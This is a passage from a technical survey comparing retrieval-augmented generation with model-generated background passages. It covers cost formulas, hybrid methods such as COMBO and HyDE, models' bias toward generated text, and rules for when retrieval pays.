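cost = [G + V + H · (1 − R) · (1 − S)] / [1 − R · (1 − S)]

G is the cost of running the system once, S is the chance that its answer is right, and V is the cost of having a person check the answer. When an answer is wrong, the person tries again with probability R and otherwise finds the answer without the system, at a cost of H. The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1.

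In an invented example, R is 0.5. A model that answers directly costs $0.001 per run and is right 30% of the time. A RAG system costs $0.05 per run and is right 90% of the time. The formula gives $0.69 per acceptable answer for direct answering and $0.21 for RAG, even though a RAG run costs 50 times as much. If a system is never right, the cost is over $1, because the person pays for the checks and still has to do the work.

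On BMW's internal tickets, a model with no documents and no extra training cost $1.43 per answer, compared with $1 for a person working alone. RAG was the most expensive approach to run but had the lowest total cost once the researchers counted human work. They compared RAG with direct answering and fine-tuning (extra training on BMW's questions and answers), but not with generate-then-read. A generated passage would probably have helped little, since the model had never seen these tickets.

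The dollar values for human work are assumptions, though the researchers report that higher labour costs did not change the ranking. The models date from 2024, and GPT-4o both wrote the questions and graded the answers. The formula also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic for facts a model doesn't know. Only about 1–3% of outcomes changed when Do Rosario and colleagues repeated their questions.

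### Updating the facts

A company that retrieves from an index can update a fact by replacing a document, while one that relies on generated background has to train its model further or wait for its provider to release a new model.

Training takes much more computation than indexing. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and embedding R tokens with a model of N_e parameters takes about 2 × N_e × R. Training therefore takes three times as much computation for the same text if the two models are the same size. But language models are often far larger than embedding models, and one with 100 times as many parameters would take 300 times as much. The difference may be larger still, because models answer more accurately about facts that appear in many training documents, so a single pass over a new document may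 not be enough.

The price gap is bigger. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, 1,250 times what it charges to embed the same text with its small model. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia collection in one pass would cost about $68,000, compared with $55 for embedding it. A company would normally train only on text that had changed, but the ratio would stay the same.

Fine-tuning through a provider may also stop being available. OpenAI has closed it to new users and will keep existing fine-tuned models running only until it retires the models they are based on. A company that trained its facts into one of these models would then have to train them into another, whereas an index of documents works with any reader model.

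### Generated documents in place of paid searches

Some developers use generated documents to save on search fees while they train a model to search. This kind of training uses a great many searches, because the model attempts each question several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, replaced the search engine with a second language model, the simulator, that writes the search results. Their method has three steps:

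1. A model answers questions with a real search engine. A language model labels each document that comes back as useful, if it contains enough to answer the query, or noisy if it doesn't.
2. The researchers train the simulator on these examples to write either kind of document on request. Its prompt includes the question and the correct answer, and asks for five documents of about 30 words each.
3. The model in training sends its searches to the simulator and earns a reward for answers that share words with the correct one. The simulator writes more noisy documents as training goes on.

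The chance of a noisy document at step i of m is

p_i = p_s + (4^(i/m) − 1)/3 × (p_e − p_s)

where p_s and p_e are the chances at the start and the end. With values of 0 and 0.75, which the researchers used for a model with 7 billion parameters, the chance is 25% halfway through training. It rises slowly at first, so the model can learn the basic format from good results before it has to cope with bad ones.

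A training run makes about 64,000 searches (64 questions × 5 attempts × 200 steps). The table shows the estimated cost of supplying the search results from each source, and the average exact match on seven question sets for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with that source.

| Source of search results in training | Cost | Exact match after training |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through a paid service | $586.70 | 32.8% |
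| Simulator, 3 billion parameters | $17.70 | 30.5% |
| Simulator, 7 billion parameters | $35.40 | 33.5% |
| Simulator, 14 billion parameters | $70.80 | 34.5% |

The simulators cost 88–97% less than Google. The smallest one produced a slightly worse model, so the fairest comparison is with the 7-billion-parameter simulator, which matched Google for 94% less. These figures include GPU rental for the simulator, but not its own training or the real searches that supplied its examples.

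The saving applies only to training. All the models in the table used Google during testing. Even with the correct answer in its prompt, which a system answering a user's question would not have, the simulator produced unreliable documents. One of the "useful" examples correctly names Tom Dumoulin as runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France but puts Geraint Thomas, the winner, in third place. Such a mistake matters little when the aim is to teach a model how to search.

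### What falling model prices change

New models often cost less than the ones they replace. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $4 for the newer Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra and $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Lower token prices reduce the cost of both methods, but they reduce the cost of generated background more, because tokens are its entire running cost. If Astra's prices fell tenfold, a generated passage would cost $1.44 per 1,000 questions, while five passages from a paid web search would cost $10.52, nearly all of it the search fee. Search fees have not fallen with model prices. Sun, Qiao and colleagues used a price of about 0.9 cents per search in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic now charge one cent. A system that searches its own index avoids the fee, and the cost of passing its results to the model would fall along with the cost of generation.

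Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of storage, licences, preparing documents or human checking. At Sturm and colleagues' figure of ten cents per check, a person's time already costs about seven times as much as a passage from GPT-6.2 Astra and over 500 times as much as one from GPT-6 Luna.

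## When should a system generate, retrieve or do both?

Generated and retrieved passages often fail on different questions, so a system can do better with both than with either alone. It can give the reader model both kinds of passage, use generated text only to improve the search, or decide for each question whether a search is worthwhile.

### Giving the reader both kinds of passage

Yu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter FiD reader both generated passages and passages retrieved by DPR. Averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, FiD scored 5.7 points higher with both kinds than with DPR's passages alone, and 4.4 points higher than with generated passages alone. Some of that gain could come from reading more text, so they also tested a smaller FiD with the number of passages fixed, replacing ten of DPR's passages with generated ones. The mixture still clearly beat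 DPR's passages alone. Merging helped less on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where accuracy was 91.8% with both kinds, 1.6 points higher than with retrieved passages alone.

Abdallah and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to read passages retrieved by DPR together with generated ones. It scored 57.4% on Natural Questions, 75.7% on TriviaQA and 53.6% on WebQuestions. The first two scores were higher than those of every system in their comparison that used only one source, but those systems used other readers, so it's unclear how much merging contributed. On WebQuestions, FiD scored higher, at 54.4%, with generated passages alone.

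Merging adds much less when the reader has not been trained for the task. Adding generated passages to DPR's raised the Natural Questions score of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) only from 28.1% to 28.9%. On TriviaQA, the model scored 54.4% with both kinds, 2.2 points more than with generated passages alone. Poor retrieved passages can even lower the score. When Abdallah and colleagues added BM25's passages to the generated ones, the Natural Questions score fell from 28.1% to 26.6% for Llama 2 (13 billion) and from 27.0% to 25.7% for Mistral 7B.

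### Pairing passages that agree

A reader model given both retrieved and generated passages has to handle conflicts between them. When asked who plays Charlotte in season 4 of *The Strain*, one system retrieved a passage that correctly names Rhona Mitra, but a generated passage named Alexandra Breckenridge, and the reader model answered Breckenridge.

This example comes from Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, who built a system called COMBO to handle such conflicts. Retrieved passages are usually true and generated ones are usually on topic, so an answer that a passage of each kind supports is probably right. COMBO starts with ten passages of each kind and works in four steps:

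1. A classifier estimates whether each retrieved passage contains evidence for the correct answer.
2. A second classifier looks at all 100 combinations of one retrieved and one generated passage. It estimates how likely the generated passage is to support the correct answer, given that the retrieved one does. This estimate is the pair's compatibility score, but the score is zero if the first classifier gave the retrieved passage a chance of 50% or less.
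3. A matching algorithm chooses the ten pairs with the highest total score, using every passage once.
4. FiD reads the pairs, starting with the most compatible. The generated passage always comes first in its pair, so that FiD can learn in training to rely on the second passage when the two conflict.

No labelled examples existed for training the classifiers, so Zhang and colleagues made them by adding and removing passages. They looked for questions that a reader model answered correctly from ten retrieved passages but incorrectly when one was removed. They then tested a generated passage in two ways, by putting it in place of the removed passage and by adding it to all ten. They labelled the removed and generated passages a consistent pair if the reader answered correctly both times, and a conflicting pair if it answered incorrectly both times.

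These are the exact match scores for a FiD reader with 770 million parameters:

| Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten retrieved | 46.7% | 61.9% | 48.1% | 59.9% |
| Ten generated | 40.3% | 67.8% | 51.5% | 42.6% |
| Both, not paired | 52.7% | 74.2% | 51.1% | 61.6% |
| Both, paired at random | 53.3% | 74.2% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2% | 74.6% | 53.0% | 61.6% |

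Most of the improvement comes from using both generated and retrieved passages. COMBO's pairing adds 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 0.4 on TriviaQA and 1.9 on WebQuestions, and random pairing accounts for part of those gains. COMBO's pairing adds nothing on HotpotQA, where questions need two facts and a single pair may not cover both.

The pairing matters most when the sources often conflict. Zhang and colleagues grouped questions by the share of pairs in which only the retrieved passage contained the answer. That share was at least half for 1.6% of the Natural Questions development set. On those questions, FiD scored 61.8% with retrieved passages alone, 56.6% with both kinds unpaired and 61.0% with COMBO. COMBO therefore undid most of the harm from the generated passages, but leaving them out worked just as well. These differences are rough because the group has only about 140 questions.

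COMBO assumes that retrieved passages are true, but a collection may contain outdated or damaged documents. A reader that has learned to rely on the retrieved passage would repeat those documents' mistakes. The classifiers also make errors. The researchers checked 150 pairs by hand and agreed with the classifiers' labels 78% of the time.

### Which passage a model sides with

The mistake about *The Strain* is typical. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested how often models side with a generated passage when a retrieved one contradicts it. They built their test set from 12,367 questions in Natural Questions and 20,150 in TriviaQA:

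1. For each question, they took the top Wikipedia passage from Contriever and had a model write a passage of about the same length.
2. The model answered the question twice, once from each passage.
3. They kept a question only if each answer appeared in the passage it was meant to come from, and only if exactly one of the two answers was right.

This left 1,120 questions from Natural Questions that GPT-4 answered correctly only with the generated passage, and 763 that it answered correctly only with the retrieved passage. Each model then answered again with both passages in the prompt, in random order. A model that always picked the better passage would score 100% on both groups.

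| Model | Only the generated passage is right: NQ / TriviaQA | Only the retrieved passage is right: NQ / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% / 94.6% | 17.7% / 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% / 94.1% | 14.9% / 18.5% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 90.2% / 92.1% | 18.6% / 20.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 70.8% / 81.2% | 21.5% / 22.2% |

The models mostly followed the generated passage whether it was right or wrong. They also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. A better retriever would not have fixed the problem, because Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters preferred generated passages almost as strongly even when the alternative was the correct Wikipedia passage, picked out by people.

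The effect of favoring generated passages depends on how often they disagree with the retrieved ones. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, only the generated passage leads to the right answer on 9.1% of questions, and only the retrieved passage does on 6.2%. Compared with reading only the retrieved passage, reading both gains about 8.3 points on the first group and loses about 5.1 on the second, a net gain of about three points. Compared with reading only the generated passage, the net gain is 0.3 points. A model that nearly always follows the generated passage gets little from the retrieved one, which probably explains why merging did so little for some of the untrained readers in Abdallah and colleagues' tests. This estimate ignores the disagreements that the filters removed.

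### Why models favour generated passages

Agreement with what the model already has in its weights is not the main reason it favors generated passages over retrieved ones. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the questions for which the model's direct answer differed from the answers in both passages. On 457 such questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.8% of the time, the retrieved passage's answer 12.9% of the time and its own direct answer 0.9% of the time.

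They then tested two features of the text, starting with its similarity to the question. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, the generated passages still overlapped with the question's wording about twice as much as the retrieved ones did (0.37 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). The preference for generated passages was generally stronger on questions where this difference was larger. A passage that repeats the question's wording often states its answer more plainly, as InstructGPT's passage about Zeus did. This evidence is a correlation, because the researchers could not get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

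The other feature was completeness, since a passage cut to a fixed length can stop in the middle of a topic, while a generated one normally finishes what it starts. Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages, cut them to the usual length and compared them with complete passages that were about equally long and equally similar to the question. They measured the preference with this score:

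preference = (G − R) / (G + R)

The score compares the share of a model's answers that match the generated passage's answer with the share that match the retrieved one's. It runs from 1, when the model always follows the generated passage, to −1, when it always follows the retrieved one. On the Natural Questions items where only the retrieved passage was right, cutting the generated passages off at the end of a sentence lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.26 for Llama 2 (13 billion). Cutting them mid-sentence made little further difference. Models therefore seem to favour passages that cover their topic fully, and developers could reduce the bias by splitting documents at the ends of sections instead of every 100 words. The scores stayed above zero, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

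All four models date from 2023, and each prompt contained only one passage of each kind. Newer models may handle conflicts better, but developers should test this before merging the two kinds of passage. The bias also matters for systems that never generate background, because web searches now return pages that language models wrote.

### Controlling how much memory counts

A model's parametric knowledge affects its answer even when the prompt contains only retrieved passages. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small controls that strengthen or weaken this influence. *SPARK* doesn't cover generated passages, but the problem is similar because the system has to weigh the model's stored knowledge against the retrieved text.

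A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, which researchers think stores much of the model's factual knowledge, and the layer adds that network's output to its input. SPARK multiplies the output by a number α before adding it:

output = input + α · FFN(input), where α = 2 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and w and b are the values that SPARK learns for that layer. α ranges from 0 to 2, and values below 1 weaken the layer's stored knowledge while values above 1 strengthen it. Training starts with w and b at zero, so α is 1 and the model is unchanged. The model then writes several answers to each training question, and SPARK adjusts w and b to favour answers that match the reference. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the learned values add less than 0.01% to their number.

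SPARK's gain over ordinary RAG depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues scored answers to six question sets by how many words they shared with the correct answers. For Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the average score was 56.0 with ordinary RAG and 67.0 with SPARK, but conventional fine-tuning reached 65.5. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 75.1 with ordinary RAG and 75.9 with SPARK.

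SPARK helped the larger model more on ConFiQA, a test with passages that contradict what models have learned. Exact match on its multi-step questions rose from 21.3% to 30.3%. But ConFiQA counts the passage's answer as correct even when it is false, so the result measures how closely the model follows the passage. A company whose documents contain mistakes may not want a model that follows them more closely.

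### Using a generated passage only to search

A system can also avoid the conflict by never showing the generated passage to the reader. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings).

Dense retrievers such as DPR need many labelled pairs of questions and passages to learn which paragraphs belong with a short question. HyDE needs no such pairs, because it compares passages with passages:

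1. A language model receives the question and an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". It writes several passages, which may contain mistakes.
2. An encoder, here Contriever, turns each passage into a list of numbers.
3. The system averages these lists, usually together with the list for the question itself.
4. It searches the collection for the real documents closest to the average and returns those.

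With N generated passages d₁ to d_N, a question q and an encoder f, the search vector is

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

For the question about Zeus, the system would search with a generated paragraph about Olympia and the games, then show the reader only the Wikipedia passages that resemble it. An invented date would reach the reader only if a real document contained the same date. Gao and colleagues also expect the encoder to drop many false details, because it has to compress the passage into a fixed number of values.

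The HyDE tests used two sets of web searches, with 43 and 54 queries. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher the nearer relevant documents are to the top of the first ten results.

| Search method | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Contriever | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| HyDE with Contriever | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Contriever trained on labelled searches | 62.1 | 63.2 |

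HyDE made an untrained retriever almost as good as a trained one on the 2019 queries, but the gap was larger on the 2020 queries. It did worse with a weaker generator, FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters), scoring 48.9 for 2019 and 52.9 for 2020. Adding FLAN-T5's passages to the trained retriever lowered its 2019 score from 62.1 to 60.2, while adding InstructGPT's raised it to 67.4. HyDE is therefore most useful when a developer has a strong language model and no labelled searches.

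False text can still mislead HyDE's search. If the model writes about the wrong person, the closest real documents may be about that person too. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) addresses the weaknesses of hypothetical documents by having a language model judge the relevance of real search results and using that feedback to improve the search. HyDE also has the costs of both methods, since it generates passages for each question and searches an index. It avoids the cost of reading the generated passages, but writing them costs more than reading them would.

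### Searching only for obscure facts

The simplest way to decide whether to retrieve for a given question is to use a rule of thumb about which facts models tend to get wrong. Models answer more accurately about popular subjects, so Mallen and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia page views a question's subject gets. Their system retrieves passages if that number is below a threshold and otherwise lets the model answer directly. They set the threshold separately for each type of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, by testing which value gave the best accuracy.

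The right threshold for retrieval depends on the model. Retrieval brought GPT-Neo, which has only 1.3 billion parameters, roughly level with GPT-3 on PopQA, so a small model benefits from retrieval on far more questions than a large one does. On EntityQuestions, a dataset with many obscure subjects, smaller models had to retrieve for most questions.

A popularity rule takes little compute, but it is better suited to test sets than to real use. A system has to identify the subject and type of a question before it can apply the threshold, and many real questions have no single subject. The rule also works poorly for facts that change, such as who runs a famous company.

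### Asking the model whether it needs help

A system could instead ask the model whether it can answer without a search. Ren and colleagues found that models of 2023 often misjudged this. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4 said it could not answer 15.2%, but it answered only 34.6% correctly by exact match. After answering, it rated 90.2% of its own answers as correct. ChatGPT said it could not answer 57.4% of the questions, but got 26.5% of those right when made to answer. It got only 42.7% right of those it had said it could answer.

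Ren and colleagues then let ChatGPT decide when to use retrieved passages. Compared with always using the passages, it was less accurate when it decided from memory alone and more accurate when it saw the passages before deciding. The second method does not save any searches, though, because the system has to retrieve the passages before the model can judge them.

Models have since become better at declining questions they can't answer, so a current model would probably be better at choosing when to search. GPT-4 erred toward overconfidence, which matters because an overconfident model skips the searches it needs most.

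### Training models to search only when needed

Many current systems let the model decide when to search as it reasons, and developers train this skill with reinforcement learning. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) examined agents trained this way and found that some answered from memory when a question needed outside information, some repeated the same query, and some sent empty or malformed queries. Attempts with any of these faults found fewer of the relevant documents and gave fewer correct answers. Hard questions may account for part of that difference, because they cause both bad searches and wrong answers.

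Needless searches are also common. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models averaged 0.620 searches per question, about 70% more than the 0.364 they had made when they first had the right answer. The avoidable excess is smaller, because a model can't be sure that its first right answer is right, and a second search may be a sensible check. Too many searches can also reduce accuracy, which rose until about seven searches and then fell. Meanwhile, the number of tokens used per correct answer grew from 722 to over 9,000.

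A reward can penalise both kinds of mistake if the training system can detect them. *HiPRAG* (2025) splits an agent's work into steps and checks each one:

- **Needless search:** the system has the model answer the step's query again without the search results. If the two answers are equivalent, the search was unnecessary.
- **Missed search:** for a step without a search, another model checks whether the reasoning and the conclusion are correct. If they are wrong, the agent should have searched.

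The second check must not penalise steps that are correct but incomplete, because that would teach the agent to search even when it could have answered from memory, which brings back the first problem.

*SAAS* (2026) is a more recent attempt to train models not to search needlessly. It measures how often a model searches when it can answer a question from its parametric knowledge. Training cut this rate by 39.4%, to an average of 60.6%, which implies that models rewarded only for correct answers had searched on practically all of these questions. The trained models also made fewer redundant searches after the first one.

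### A rule for when retrieval pays

Whether a needless search matters depends on what it costs compared with a wrong answer. Let e_m be the share of wrong answers when the model answers from memory, and e_r the share with retrieval. Let c_m and c_r be the cost of running each method once, and L the loss from one wrong answer. The expected cost per question is then

from memory: c_m + e_m · L

with retrieval: c_r + e_r · L

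Retrieval is cheaper overall when

(e_m − e_r) · L > c_r − c_m

Dividing both sides by the difference in error rates gives the smallest loss at which retrieval pays, provided that it does reduce errors:

L > (c_r − c_m) / (e_m − e_r)

In August 2026 tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was wrong 55.4% of the time when it answered directly, at $0.0006 per question. With OpenAI's file search, it was wrong 1.9% of the time, at $0.047 per question. Retrieval therefore added about $0.046 per question and lowered the error rate by 53.5 percentage points, so it saves money if a wrong answer costs more than about 9 cents. This is true of almost any question that matters to a business.

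The table applies the same calculation to all three products. The Google and CustomGPT.ai products use models other than GPT-5.4, so their rows compare each complete product to GPT-5.4 answering directly and don't isolate the effect of retrieval.

| Product | Wrong answers | Extra cost per question | Retrieval pays if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google File Search | 3.0% | $0.0012 | 0.2 cents |
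| OpenAI file search | 1.9% | $0.046 | 9 cents |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.3% | $0.099 | 19 cents |

Whether retrieval is worth its cost depends heavily on how many errors it prevents. If the model already knows a subject well and retrieval removes only two errors per 100 questions, the threshold for OpenAI's product rises from 9 cents to about $2.30. Retrieval can also add errors. On 500 TriviaQA questions, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4's exact match score fell from 75.8% to 69.0% when it read passages from a dense retriever. If its error rate rose accordingly, retrieval would not have been worthwhile even if it were free.

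Developers should therefore measure the gap on their own questions, since the 53.5 points above come from a test that favours retrieval.

The rule can also compare retrieval with generated background. No one has measured GPT-5.4's error rate with generated passages on these questions, so suppose that a 300-token passage lowered it by ten points, to 45.4%. The passage would add about half a cent per question. Generation would then be the cheapest choice only if a wrong answer cost between about 5 and 9.5 cents. Below that range direct answering would be cheaper, and above it retrieval would be. Generation makes more sense where no index exists or where the cost of building one would be spread over few questions.

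For a system that decides whether to search for each question, the rule can be used to compare needless searches with missed ones. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1. A needless search wastes 4.6 cents. If the model has a 50% chance of being wrong without documents and a 2% chance with them, skipping the search saves 4.6 cents but adds 48 cents in expected losses. The net loss is 43.4 cents, about as much as nine needless searches, so at these prices searching too often is a much smaller problem than being too confident to search. Needless searches matter more when wrong answers cost less or when repeated searches start to lower accuracy.

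### Delay, declined answers and sources

The rule leaves out the time users spend waiting. GPT-5.4 took a median of 3.0 seconds to answer directly and 9.2 seconds with file search. If an employee who earns $30 an hour does nothing else during the extra 6.2 seconds, the delay costs about 5 cents, more than the search itself. Counting the delay raises the threshold from 9 to 18 cents per wrong answer, or from $2.30 to about $4.90 for a two-point gap. Delay matters less for work that runs in the background.

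The rule also assigns no cost to a declined question, although someone still has to find the answer. In the tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 declined 16.0% of questions when answering directly and 3.3% with file search. If a declined question costs half as much as a wrong answer, the threshold falls from about 9 to about 8 cents.

Declined answers make a bigger difference for cautious models. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 2% of the questions in its benchmark, so the rule would suggest that it has almost no use for retrieval. But it also declined or only partly answered as many as half of them, and documents might have supplied those answers. To include this, a developer can add a term for declined questions, where d_m and d_r are the shares that the model declines from memory and with retrieval, and D is the cost of each one:

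(e_m − e_r) · L + (d_m − d_r) · D > c_r − c_m

Finally, the rule leaves out the value of knowing where a claim came from. When someone has to check every answer, having the source at hand can save minutes of paid time per claim. At $30 an hour, one minute costs 50 cents, over ten times what OpenAI's file search adds to the cost of a question. Retrieval can therefore be worth paying for even when it doesn't reduce errors.
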